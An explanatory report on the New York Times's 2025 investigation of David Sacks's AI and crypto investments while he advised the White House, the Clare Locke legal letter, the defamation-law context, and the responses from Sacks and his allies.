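# How David Sacks and His Allies Answered the New York Times Investigation of His Conflicts of Interest

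## What the Times reported about David Sacks

David Sacks is an American technology investor who served as President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency from January 2025 until March 2026, a job most news outlets called "AI and crypto czar". He was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early years, later founded and sold Yammer, a workplace communications company, and in 2017 helped start Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm through which he holds many of his investments. He also co-hosts "All-In", a podcast about technology, markets and politics.

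On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Its central charge was that Sacks was helping to write federal policy on AI and crypto while he and Craft still owned stakes in hundreds of companies that the policy could help. Sacks denied the charge, and the dispute that followed was about both the facts and what counts as a conflict of interest.

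Cecilia Kang, Tripp Mickle, Ryan Mac, David Yaffe-Bellany and Theodore Schleifer wrote the story, which was about 4,000 words long. Mac discussed it on public radio (KQED, *How Trump's AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets*). Eric Lipton, a Times investigative reporter, had co-written a September 2025 story about Sacks and chip sales to the United Arab Emirates but did not co-write this one.

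### The job and the rules around it

Trump named Sacks to the post on 5 December 2024. The job carried no salary and, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, would not be full-time. Sacks took it on the condition that he could go on working with Craft. He could do so because he was a special government employee. These are temporary federal officials, paid or unpaid, whom the government expects to serve no more than 130 days in a 365-day period and who may keep outside work.

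Such an official can easily have a conflict of interest, meaning their decisions in office could affect their own finances, whether or not the money influences those decisions. One remedy is to divest, which means to sell or give up the investment. Another is an ethics waiver, which is written permission to work on matters affecting the official's own finances that the criminal conflict-of-interest law would otherwise forbid.

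Sacks sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to a spokesperson's statement summarised in *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (Nusca, 2025). He also received two waivers, one covering AI and one covering crypto. So the Times reporters were asking what he still owned after going through the ethics process, not accusing him of avoiding it.

### 708 investments

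The Times reporters relied largely on Sacks's public ethics filings. They counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'* gives both figures. The San Francisco news site SFist (2025) puts the Times's count of crypto investments at 20.

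AI companies are hard to count because in 2025 nearly every software start-up described itself as one. The Times found 438 holdings that the filings list as software or hardware companies, although the firms market themselves as AI businesses or have "AI" in their names. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* presents these as an addition to the 449 AI companies, but that cannot be right, because the sum would be 887 and the total is 708. The two groups must overlap by at least 179 companies, and probably by far more. The 449 is therefore best read as the reporters' own classification, and a stricter definition of an AI company would lower it.

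But the labels had consequences, and SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* cites Palantir, a data-analysis company with large federal contracts, as an example. The waiver that let Sacks keep his Palantir holding described it as a "software-as-a-service" company, not an AI company. Palantir's own marketing offers customers "AI-Powered Automation for Every Decision".

The filings omit the value of Sacks's remaining AI and crypto stakes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 449 holdings make up a large or small part of his wealth. They also omit the dates on which he sold the assets he had promised to sell. Those dates matter because an official has a conflict if he works on a rule that moves a stock's price while he still owns the stock, but not if he sold it beforehand. The Times wrote that these gaps made it "difficult to determine whether his government service has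 netted him profits".

### Chip exports and the Emirati deal

Of the policies the Times covered, AI chip exports involved the most money. The most advanced chips come mainly from the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts their sale to many countries, chiefly to keep them from China. Sacks argued for looser limits. Like many technology executives, he held that the United States would lead in AI if the rest of the world built its data centres on American chips. The Times reported that the policies he backed could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales, and dwelt on his relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

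The $200 billion is an upper bound on what chipmakers might sell, and it doesn't measure what Sacks might earn. It supports the headline's claim about Sacks's "friends" much better than its claim about "himself."

The sale of chips to the United Arab Emirates was the most concrete case. The November story returned to it, but the September story gives the fullest account of Sacks's part. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* reproduces the September story as part of the paper's prize-winning entry for investigative reporting. In the spring of 2025, several officials on the National Security Council wanted to restrict foreign access to the best chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired six council officials, including David Feith, who had pushed that plan. Sacks then became a key figure in the talks. In meetings from late April, he argued that sales to the Middle East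 should be effectively unlimited, with suitable safeguards.

In early May a new proposal raised the number of chips for the Emirates from about 100,000 a year to 500,000. A fifth of them would go to G42, a technology company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. Some American officials wanted the Emirates to first promise to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks said more demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could settle the security guarantees later. His side won, and Trump announced the agreement in Abu Dhabi that month, though it still needed final approval.

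Sacks's financial connection to the deal was indirect. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund, was an early investor in Craft. Sheikh Tahnoon, who now oversees the fund, was on the other side of the negotiations. A Craft spokeswoman called the investment a "tiny percentage" of the firm's funds. Until at least March 2025, Sacks also had money in a stock fund that included TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, though the size of that stake is not public. The White House replied that he had "no financial interest in the U.A.E. chip deal" and had joined the negotiations only in May, slightly later than the Times reported.

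In September, the Times reported that an Emirati investment firm had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, to pay for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. This left World Liberty holding money it could invest for a return. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, stood to gain from the company. The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered this deal in exchange for the chip deal, or vice versa. Some retellings went further, including SFist's, which describes an Emirati prince handing $2 billion to World Liberty and the White House handing over the chips straight afterwards.

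### BitGo and the GENIUS Act

Craft was linked to World Liberty through a company called BitGo, which was also at the centre of the Times's main crypto allegation. World Liberty's currency is a stablecoin, a crypto token designed to stay worth one dollar. An issuer exchanges tokens for dollars and keeps the dollars in reserve, and BitGo's business includes storing such reserves. Sacks backed the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and gave stablecoins a federal legal framework. More stablecoins in circulation should mean more reserves to store, so BitGo stood to gain, and Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo.

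The BitGo stake is the closest the story comes to tracing a policy to Sacks's own money, because the law, the company and the percentage are all known. BitGo was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would put a market price on the stake. The 7.8% stake is worth $78 million for every $1 billion of BitGo's value, but that money would belong to Craft and the investors in its funds, and Sacks's personal share is not public. In an ethics waiver, White House lawyers had judged the holding too small to affect his work. Craft exited the investment in 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by an advocacy group critical of Sacks.

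The GENIUS Act helped the stablecoin business as a whole. An adviser with no stake in BitGo could have supported it for the reasons Sacks gave, so his support does not by itself show that the stake influenced him.

The same difficulty is clearer with Anduril, a defence company in Craft's portfolio. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to shape and the White House released in July 2025, urged the Pentagon to work with American AI companies. In September, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract to design prototypes of a headset combining night vision with AI. Gizmodo treats this as the story's main example. But an Anduril spokesperson told the Times that the company was already talking to the Army before the plan's release, and that its founder, Palmer Luckey, was an obvious choice because of his record in designing headsets. If the spokesperson is right about the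 timing, the plan cannot have started those talks. It might have helped them along, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

### The podcast

The last main allegation concerned prominence and access more than shareholdings. The Times reported that Sacks's government position had raised the profile of "All-In", the podcast he partly owned. Its best evidence was "Winning the AI Race", a summit in Washington on 23 July 2025 that launched a policy Sacks had helped to write. Trump was the main speaker. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the hosts were the podcast and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts interviewed guests on stage, including Vice President JD Vance and Huang.

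According to SFist's account of the Times story, the podcast planned to charge sponsors $1 million each for access to a private reception, and the White House balked. SFist adds that Visa and the New York Stock Exchange ended up as the hosts, but Fortune's report from the day and Nusca's later summary both list Sacks's podcast or its company as a host. SFist may have confused hosts with sponsors. The sponsorship plan is evidence of what the podcast's business side hoped to earn, but it doesn't show how much Sacks personally made from the summit, if anything.

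### What the story documented and what it did not show

The Times documented that Sacks and Craft held the stakes, that Sacks took the policy positions, and that technology executives got significant access to the White House through him. It did not document any decision he made in order to profit or put a dollar figure on any gain.

The story is inconsistent about whether Sacks has already benefited. Its headline says he "Is Benefiting Himself", but the conclusion that Fortune (2025) quoted in its December newsletter is milder, saying that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit". A person can be in a position to benefit without having benefited yet, and the evidence supports the milder wording. Sacks emphasized this difference in his reply.

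Because Sacks has 449 AI-related stakes, almost any policy that favours the AI industry will favour something he owns. This makes his potential conflict of interest very broad, but it also makes any single match between a policy and a company weak evidence of motive, because matches would turn up even if he never thought about his investments. An investor who sincerely believes in light regulation and American chip exports would probably buy these companies and give the same advice. The Times's evidence cannot distinguish that investor from one who gives the advice for the money.

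An official has a conflict of interest when their decisions could affect their own finances. This does not require proof of a corrupt motive, which is a much higher bar. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, likewise found from public documents that Sacks and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. The Times is therefore not the only source for their large remaining holdings.

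### From the first questions to publication

The Times spent about five months on the story. Sacks said its five reporters began in the summer of 2025 and sent him their findings for response in a series of fact-checks. As the reporting went on, he hired Clare Locke, a Virginia law firm that specialises in defamation. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) gives no date for the hiring, but before publication the firm wrote to the Times urging it to abandon the article. The Times published on Sunday, 30 November 2025. Sacks posted a rebuttal on X the same day, along with the firm's four-page letter to the paper's general counsel.

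## The Clare Locke letter sent before publication

Sacks's lawyers wrote the letter before the story ran, to dispute it and warn of legal consequences if the Times published it. An extract in *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times*, an article on the crypto news site Protos, refers to claims that the Times "intends to publish". Sacks posted the letter on the day the story ran, which misled some outlets into treating it as a reply to the published story. TheWrap, for example, described it as his attorney's response to "a Sunday story".

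Press accounts don't give the letter's date or the name of the lawyer who signed it, but it seems to have come late in the reporting. The lawyers remarked that the story had taken five months, according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*, and they mentioned a passage that the Times had already removed. The reporting lasted five months in all, so the lawyers probably wrote in November 2025.

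### What the lawyers wrote

Clare Locke addressed the four-page letter to the Times's general counsel, its senior in-house lawyer, which moved the argument from the reporters to the people who judge legal risk. Newsrooms commonly have a lawyer read a sensitive story before it runs. The Reporters Committee's *private figure*, a collection of its legal guides for journalists, calls this step pre-publication review or "vetting".

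The lawyers first attacked the reporters' motives, charging that they had "clear marching orders" to find a conflict of interest and that the paper had "set out to sully Mr. Sacks' reputation". Assigning five people to examine an official's investments is ordinary, but the lawyers accused the Times of settling on the answer beforehand. Outsiders can't check this because nobody has published the reporters' instructions.

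They then disputed particular claims, which The Block and TheWrap summarise:

- The Times had wrongly suggested that Sacks worked on AI policy for a time without an ethics letter covering AI.
- He did not owe further financial disclosures about his crypto-related holdings, and he had sold what he agreed to sell within the deadlines.
- He had not influenced government purchasing or promoted particular technology companies. The lawyers called some of these claims "completely made up".
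- He had given up any "All-In" revenue tied to AI or crypto companies, and the podcast had not held its AI summit for financial gain.
- There was nothing improper in his relationship with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and a dinner between them that the Times had asked about never took place.

In the letter, the lawyers were responding to questions and draft claims, so their responses are not a list of errors in the published article. The Times may have dropped or reworded some of the claims after reading the letter. In accounts of the letter, the lawyers do not dispute the count of 708 technology investments, which is the factual basis of the story.

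In much of the rest of the letter, the lawyers argued about interpretation. They accused the Times of a "willful misunderstanding" of special government employees, a category that Congress created to bring in outside experts, and said that government ethics officials had cleared Sacks. They added that his divestments had cost him money. According to Protos, they also argued that the piece belonged in the opinion pages. That is an odd argument for defamation lawyers to make, because American law protects opinion more strongly than factual reporting. It suggests that much of their objection was to the conclusions the reporters drew from facts that both sides accepted.

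The lawyers also accused the Times of playing down similar or worse conflicts among Democrats who had held the same status, naming Anita Dunn and Huma Abedin. Dunn advised President Biden and came from a political consulting firm. Abedin, a longtime aide to Hillary Clinton, did private consulting while working part-time for the State Department. The Times reported on Abedin's two roles in 2013, when they became public, so the complaint has to be about emphasis. Even if the paper was softer on Democrats, that wouldn't make any sentence about Sacks false, and in a lawsuit the comparison could only help to show bias.

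The lawyers then demanded that the Times "abandon its article". If it would not, they wrote, the paper had an "ethical and legal obligation" to reconsider its claims and to talk further with Sacks or his representatives. This overstates the legal obligation. American law does not generally require a newspaper to reconsider a story because its subject objects, although a paper that ignores good evidence takes a risk.

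The lawyers named that risk in their closing section, warning that continuing with the article would show "reckless disregard for the truth or subjective knowledge of falsity". The wording closely follows the test a court would apply if Sacks sued.

### How such a letter puts pressure on a publisher

A pre-publication letter gives the publisher the subject's denials and any supporting evidence, which good reporters want because it can make a story more accurate. The letter also warns the publisher that the subject may sue. *Pre-publication and Post-publication*, the British law firm JMW's description of its services, lists both tasks and a third, asking a court to block publication. The First Amendment makes such orders extremely rare in the United States, so Clare Locke could demand that the Times abandon the article but had no realistic way to force it to.

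What the lawyers could do was make publication look more expensive. Suppose a publisher sees a probability *p* that the subject will sue. Defending the case would cost *D*, and there is a probability *q* of losing and paying damages *A*. The expected legal cost of publishing is then

*p* × (*D* + *q* × *A*).

As an illustration, if a defence costs $2 million and the publisher has a 5% chance of losing and paying $10 million in damages, the expected cost of a lawsuit is $2.5 million. If the letter raises the publisher's estimate of the chance of being sued, *p*, from 2% to 10%, the expected cost of publishing rises from $50,000 to $250,000. That might lead a small website to drop a story, though probably not the Times. The choice of law firm matters because a letter from lawyers who have taken media companies to trial raises *p* more than the same letter from a general practice would.

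Suing also carries risks for the plaintiff. Law360's *Baldoni's Studio Owes NYT $170K For Failed Defamation Suit* reports that a New York judge ordered the production company of the actor and director Justin Baldoni to pay the Times more than $170,000 in legal fees after the company's defamation claims failed. A rich plaintiff can easily afford that, but must also hand over documents and testify under oath, which may be the bigger deterrent for an official whose finances are the subject of the case.

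The letter also creates a record. If Sacks sued, his lawyers could use it to show what the Times knew before it published, though how much that would help depends on the legal standard.

### Actual malice and why a denial doesn't prove it

As a senior government adviser, Sacks would have to prove "actual malice" to win a defamation suit. Kennedy explains in *Times v. Sullivan*, a page of the blog Media Nation, that a public official must show that a statement was false and defamatory, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice has little to do with spite. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court threw out a $500,000 award to a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, who had sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained errors.

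In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court made "reckless disregard" much harder to prove than carelessness. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had repeated on television a union member's false accusation against a deputy sheriff without checking it. The Court ruled for St. Amant because failing to investigate was not enough to prove reckless disregard. The plaintiff had to show that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement. But a publisher can't escape liability just by professing good faith. A jury may infer doubt if, for example, the publisher had obvious reasons to distrust its source.

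*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) would be the most helpful case for Sacks. A newspaper in Hamilton, Ohio, reported a woman's claim that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, had promised her and her sister jobs and a trip for helping with an investigation. Connaughton and several other witnesses denied it. Nobody at the paper interviewed the sister, who could have confirmed or refuted the story, or listened to a tape that Connaughton had supplied. The Supreme Court upheld a $200,000 award because the jury could find that the paper had deliberately avoided the truth.

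In the same opinion, the Court accepted that the press need not believe "denials, however vehement". People deny true accusations as readily as false ones, so a denial alone gives a reporter little reason to reconsider, while a document or a witness can give much more. For example, if Sacks's lawyers merely denied the supposed gap in his ethics clearance for AI, the Times could weigh their word against its other information. But if they supplied a dated ethics letter and the Times printed the claim without reading the letter, Sacks would have evidence closer to Connaughton's tape. Press accounts mention no documents enclosed with the Clare Locke letter, though Sacks says his side had debunked the accusations "in detail" during the earlier exchanges.

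The "marching orders" charge also has a legal use, because under *Harte-Hanks* a jury may consider a hostile motive alongside other evidence of actual malice, though motive alone cannot prove it. Clare Locke had used this approach before, when it represented Nicole Eramo, a University of Virginia dean, against *Rolling Stone* over a discredited article about a campus rape. The judge who let that case go to trial included the writer's preconceptions about the story among the evidence a jury could weigh.

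Sacks would still have had a hard case. The Times took his holdings from his own ethics filings, so its reporters had good reason to believe what they wrote about them. His best target was probably the headline's claim that he "Is Benefiting Himself", since the article did not put a figure on any gain. The Times could answer that the headline was a conclusion drawn from facts given in the article. His lawyers would also need to show what the editors believed when they published it, and their letter alone could not do that.

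Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *actual malice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, that in the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in a suit against CNN. Dershowitz had hoped to overturn *Sullivan*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to criticise the *Sullivan* standard, but it remains the law.

### The dinner that didn't make the story

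The alleged dinner with Huang is the clearest example of how the Times handled a denial. The reporters had information that Sacks and Huang had dined together, which would have been minor evidence that the two were close. When they asked Sacks about it, he said it never happened, and the Times left it out. In his post on X, Sacks listed the "fabricated dinner with a leading tech CEO" among the false accusations he said he had faced.

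Sacks could not have sued over the dinner claim as part of the article, because the article did not include it. Defamation requires a false and damaging statement "published to a third party", according to *Legal Protections for Media*, a slide presentation for journalists. A reporter who puts a claim to Sacks or his lawyer is talking to the subject, not to a third party. Most people who know about the dinner claim learned of it because Sacks himself made the dispute public. Even in print, a dinner with a chief executive would hardly have damaged his reputation without some further suggestion of wrongdoing.

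Sacks's lawyers presented the omission as part of a pattern in which the reporters moved from "non-scandal to non-scandal". Gizmodo disagreed, saying that journalists normally ask about a claim and drop it if the subject refutes it. Gizmodo has the better argument about the dinner, because fact-checking exists to catch such mistakes, and removing a claim after a denial is some evidence that a paper cares about the truth. The Times might have cut the claim because it could not confirm it, so the omission doesn't prove that the dinner never happened.

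The episode could have helped Sacks if the person who told the Times about the dinner had also supplied claims that it did print. The mistake would then have given the reporters a reason to doubt that source, which is relevant under *St. Amant*. But nobody has said publicly where the dinner claim came from, and the information about his holdings came from filings.

### Should the lawyers have asked for a retraction?

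Protos mocked the letter for asking the Times to "abandon" its article and never mentioning a retraction. Protos argued that abandoning an article has no meaning in journalism, and that in law it would mean giving up ownership, which would leave the piece online for anyone to use.

This misreads the letter. The lawyers were writing about a story still in preparation, so there was nothing to retract, and "abandon" meant "don't publish". Clare Locke's website also lists pre-publication counselling and post-publication retractions as separate services.

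The criticism makes more sense if it is about what Sacks did after the story was published. He posted the old letter, and no news report mentions a new one asking for a correction. Such a request can matter in court. In California, for example, a person who doesn't demand a correction from a newspaper within 20 days of learning about the article can generally recover only proven financial losses. If Sacks was seriously preparing to sue, demanding a correction would have been a sensible next step.

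### Clare Locke's record

Tom Clare and Libby Locke, who are married, left the large firm Kirkland & Ellis and founded Clare Locke in 2014. Its best-known result is the $787.5 million settlement that Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion in 2023, in a case Clare Locke worked on with two other firms. It also won Eramo's case against *Rolling Stone*, in which the jury awarded about $3 million.

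Clare Locke's successes against the Times have been procedural. The firm persuaded an appeals court to revive Sarah Palin's suit over an editorial, but juries found for the paper in 2022 and again in 2025. It also defeated the Times's early motion to dismiss a suit by Project Veritas, a conservative activist group, though that ruling did not decide who was right.

Clare Locke tries to stop stories before publication as well as handling lawsuits. The firm counts flawed stories "that never get published" among its "biggest victories", and its profile of Locke credits her with having "killed" flawed articles at outlets including the Times. The firm has an interest in making these claims, and outsiders can't verify that it stopped articles that never appeared.

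The best independent evidence is anecdotal and comes from The Daily Beast's 2018 article *New York Times, NBC, and '60 Minutes' Bigwigs Hired These Media Assassins*. Three unnamed sources said that the *Washington Post* left out reporting on Jeff Fager, then executive producer of *60 Minutes*, after Clare Locke sent several letters threatening to sue. The *Post* replied that outside pressure does not determine what it publishes. The website Zambia Reports took down articles about a businessman the firm represented. David Marchant, who runs the site OffshoreAlert, refused to remove a court document about the same man and said he never heard from the firm again.

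Theodore Boutrous, a lawyer who often defends the press, told The Daily Beast that firms sending such letters "rarely sue" and that the threats put the most pressure on small publications without lawyers. Techdirt has similarly accused the health insurer UnitedHealth, a Clare Locke client, of using legal threats against journalists, filmmakers and doctors. Tom Clare rejects this description of the work, saying the firm gives journalists facts and evidence they need to decide what to publish.

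Both accounts can be true of different letters, or of different parts of one letter. Nobody has published a count of how many letters the firm sends, how many stories change as a result, or how often a suit follows. Sacks's letter failed in its main demand, since the article ran. Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether the letter also led the Times to soften or cut particular passages. The Times had already dropped the dinner from the story when the lawyers wrote, so the letter did not cause that change.

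### No lawsuit has surfaced

Some early summaries misstated the legal position. TBPN Digest's *David Sacks fires back at NYT 'hoax factory' hit piece* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, stated that Sacks "is suing" the Times. He had hired a defamation firm and posted its letter, neither of which starts a lawsuit. On the same day, Keely's *White House Crypto Czar Hired Clare Locke Amid NYT Probe* (2025) reported more accurately that Sacks had hired the firm to "combat" the investigation.

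As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Sacks had sued over the article. A suit by a former White House adviser against the Times would be widely covered, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that he hasn't filed one. Suing would also now be difficult, because New York, California, Texas and Virginia generally give defamation plaintiffs one year, which ended on 30 November 2026 for the online article. A few states allow longer, and a complaint filed just before the deadline might not have been reported yet.

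No report of a retraction has surfaced either, and the Times said after publication that it stood by the story. A small correction would be easier to miss, because newspapers usually add small corrections to the article without announcing them.

The Times lost a libel case in August 2026, its first such defeat in more than 60 years according to Kennedy. A jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former University of Alabama basketball player, after the paper wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting. The closest equivalent in the Sacks dispute to that specific false statement was the claim about the dinner, which the Times had removed.

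## Sacks's public rebuttal and the allies who defended him

Sacks answered the article on X the afternoon it appeared, under the heading "INSIDE NYT'S HOAX FACTORY". Protos put the post at a little over 250 words, too short for a detailed refutation, so Sacks attached the Clare Locke letter to provide one. Press coverage soon confused the two documents. "Hoax factory" and "nothing burger" are Sacks's own phrases. "Hit piece" came from his lawyers, although Cryptonewz's *Trump's Crypto Czar David Sacks Blasts NYT "Hit Piece"* credited it to him. He later used the phrase himself on the next "All-In" episode, where he defended himself at much greater length. StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025) is a transcript of that episode, dated 6 December.

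In the post, he argued that the Times had kept changing its accusations and that its anecdotes didn't support its headline. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, had already told the paper that government service had cost him money, and he developed that argument on the podcast.

### Did the accusations keep changing?

"Every time we would prove an accusation false, NYT pivoted to the next allegation," Sacks wrote. His examples were the Nvidia dinner that the Times had cut, "nonexistent promises of access to the president" and claims that he had influenced defence contracts. On the podcast, he said that every couple of weeks the reporters emailed his side the story they planned to write, broken into numbered claims, and allowed about 24 hours for a reply. One section he showed on screen began at point 33.

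A Times spokesperson told The Block that the paper's reporters had no agenda, and said they follow up leads, "verify them in good faith with the subjects involved" and then "publish what we confirm". Gizmodo (2025) made much the same point, which applies to the dinner and the other claims the Times dropped. Sacks would have had a much stronger grievance if the Times had printed those claims.

Sacks's complaint that the Times never changed its conclusion was stronger than his complaint about pivoting. He wrote that the paper was at no point "willing to update the premise of their story." Only the drafts could show whether he was right, and the email he showed on the podcast is a fragment of one. In it, the reporters planned to write that Jensen Huang had made a convincing argument to Sacks that selling chips to rival countries would get them hooked on American technology, and that Sacks had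 then taken the argument to the White House. Sacks said the Times removed the dinner from this account but kept the rest.

The published text is weaker. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Sacks and Huang "forged a tight bond this spring", citing three people, and that Sacks "echoed" Huang's ideas in meetings, which he could have done if he already agreed with them. The Times had dropped the meal and the claim that Huang persuaded him.

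The other accusations on Sacks's list also seem to have survived in narrower form. The article says that the podcast offered sponsors a private reception and other events at a summit with Trump, but not that anyone promised access to him. It mentions Anduril's Army contract without claiming that Sacks helped win it. Fact-checking should narrow claims in this way, though a less charitable reader could say that the article still implies things the evidence didn't support.

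Sacks also complained that the paper printed only selected parts of his side's answers. Newspapers do this in nearly every story, and the reporters quoted or paraphrased Hoffman in eight places.

### The anecdotes and the headline

Sacks had a stronger case when he wrote that the Times had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline". Some journalists who don't admire him agreed. Eric Newcomer, who covers venture capital, wrote in *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Shows the Power of Perceptions in the AI Race* (Renbarger, Newcomer and Weber, 2025) that the project "never quite came up with a smoking gun". Dan Primack of Axios also played down the story, arguing that Sacks's positions matched what he had always believed and that hardly any active venture capitalist could avoid owning companies that AI policy affects. Gizmodo replied that nobody has to give the job to a venture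 capitalist. The Times itself was milder in its statement than in its headline, saying that the article "documents the ethical complexities and intertwined interests of his dual roles".

Several of the anecdotes seem weaker in light of the replies. In July 2025 Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, announced $22 million in new funding and advertised the involvement of Craft, "co-founded by White House A.I. adviser David Sacks". Vultron's chief executive said the company had secured the money before Sacks took office. Sacks also stayed on the board of Glue, a workplace chat company he helped found, which announced $20 million in October, partly from Craft. Hoffman said that Glue had completed that round in 2024 and that Sacks kept the board seat because "it was allowed". If these dates are right, his government job can't have brought in the money, though he still had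 an interest in both companies.

Hoffman is less convincing on BitGo, the crypto company in which Craft held 7.8%. She said the GENIUS Act "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". But a law can help a company without singling it out, and BitGo said on its website that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. The New York Times valued Craft's stake at more than $130 million, using BitGo's 2023 valuation.

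The headline also said that Sacks's "friends" were benefiting. Sacks said his spokesperson had asked the reporters which friends they meant, and the reporters couldn't name one. Huang is a weak example of a friend, since the article says the two had not met before Sacks joined the administration. Nvidia added that its main contact on foreign chip sales was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Sacks's podcast partners are better examples. In 2025 they interviewed Lutnick and three other Cabinet secretaries, and "All-In" posted a video of a private Oval Office tour with Trump.

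On the podcast, Sacks went through the article's central paragraph sentence by sentence. He denied having "positioned himself" to benefit, saying he already owned the investments. That doesn't help him much, since holding both the investments and the job put him in that position. His objection to the phrase "ties to" AI was fairer, because the phrase could cover almost any company. He was also right that he had disclosed the holdings himself and that nobody had "uncovered" them. The Verge's *Why is Silicon Valley rallying behind David Sacks?* wrongly calls them "undisclosed".

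### What the job cost him

Sacks said on "All-In" that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars of positions in promising technology ventures". These included stakes in almost 100 investment funds, which he said went for roughly half their fair market value. That is broadly plausible, because fund stakes have no public market and a seller in a hurry has to accept a lower price. He also sold shares in Musk's xAI for well below their price in the company's next funding round. He concluded that the job had "cost me a lot of money" rather than benefited him.

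Sacks has not published a list of the sales, but even if the figures are right, they cover only the assets he sold, while the Times was writing about the ones he kept. Someone can lose money by serving in government and still have a conflict of interest. Suppose an investor sells fund stakes worth $100 million for $50 million, keeps other holdings worth $200 million, and then backs a policy that raises the value of those holdings by 10%, or $20 million. He is $30 million worse off than before he took the job, but he lost the $50 million before he gave any advice on the policy, and the advice was worth $20 million to him.

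The xAI example slightly weakens his defense. He measured his loss by how much the company's price rose after he sold. If investors were paying more for AI companies generally, some of his remaining AI stakes probably rose in value too. His filings don't list the values of those stakes, so outsiders can't calculate whether he gained or lost overall.

The sales do rebut the cruder charge that Sacks took the job to get rich. As he said, he could more easily have made money by carrying on as before. His co-hosts went further, arguing that already wealthy people don't need to self-deal. That is a guess about character, and many rich people keep trying to get richer.

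One of the hosts also asked Sacks why he hadn't used a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages an official's assets without telling the official what the trust holds. California Governor Gavin Newsom had said that week that Sacks should have used one. Sacks answered that officials rarely use blind trusts and that one couldn't have worked for him because his children are minors. The second reason is puzzling, because the federal ethics statute expressly allows a qualified blind trust to benefit an official's minor children. He may have had a different kind of trust in mind.

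### The podcast's money and the July summit

Hoffman told The New York Times that Sacks had given up "All-In" revenue connected with AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could still share in income from event tickets and the podcast's $1,200 tequila. Using the $7,500 ticket price and public estimates of attendance, The Times estimated that ticket sales for the podcast's annual conference rose from about $15 million in 2024 to $21 million in 2025. Actual sales would be lower if some tickets were free or discounted.

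The hosts replied that "All-In" had gained nothing from Sacks's job. One thought its audience had peaked just before the 2024 election. Another said speakers now refused to appear because of the link with Trump. That may be true of some guests, but four Cabinet secretaries did appear.

In the same episode, the hosts thanked Oracle, the crypto exchange OKX and the New York Stock Exchange for partnering with them on a Formula 1 weekend in Las Vegas. The podcast was still doing business with a crypto company, so Sacks's promise to give up a share of sponsorship money mattered in practice. The podcast's accounts aren't public, so outsiders can't verify how it divides the income. Even if Sacks gives up that share, he still benefits from any growth in the value of the business, which he partly owns.

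According to the Times, Sacks first planned for "All-In" to be the sole host of the AI summit on 23 July 2025, and the podcast sent potential sponsors a $1 million proposal. Two people familiar with the episode said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not want the administration to seem to endorse the podcast's brand and called for a co-host. Sacks then brought in the organisers of the Hill and Valley Forum. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the event, but the organisers wouldn't disclose how much they paid.

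Hoffman said that "All-In" lost money on the summit and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred". One of the hosts added that they gave the tickets away and spent more than $1 million. These statements are compatible with the Times's account of what the podcast had asked for. The lawyers' claim that "All-In" wasn't seeking financial gain is harder to judge. If costs were close to $1 million, two sponsors at the asking price would have more than covered them. But the large asking price might have been an opening bid to pay for an expensive event.

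### What the technology executives said

Michigan Public reported that dozens of Sacks's friends in the technology industry defended him on X. Many said that the government needs people with his knowledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on 1 December that Sacks "really understands AI and cares about the US leading in innovation" and that he was "grateful we have him". Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wrote on 30 November that he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary".

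Chamath Palihapitiya made the fullest version of the argument on the podcast. He said that if the press treats experience as a conflict, experienced people will stay away and leave government to those who have never done anything. The argument has some merit, because other investors will notice if Sacks really took half price for his fund stakes. But the deterrent is the requirement to sell, which the Times did not impose. Sacks would also have understood AI just as well after selling the rest of his AI holdings.

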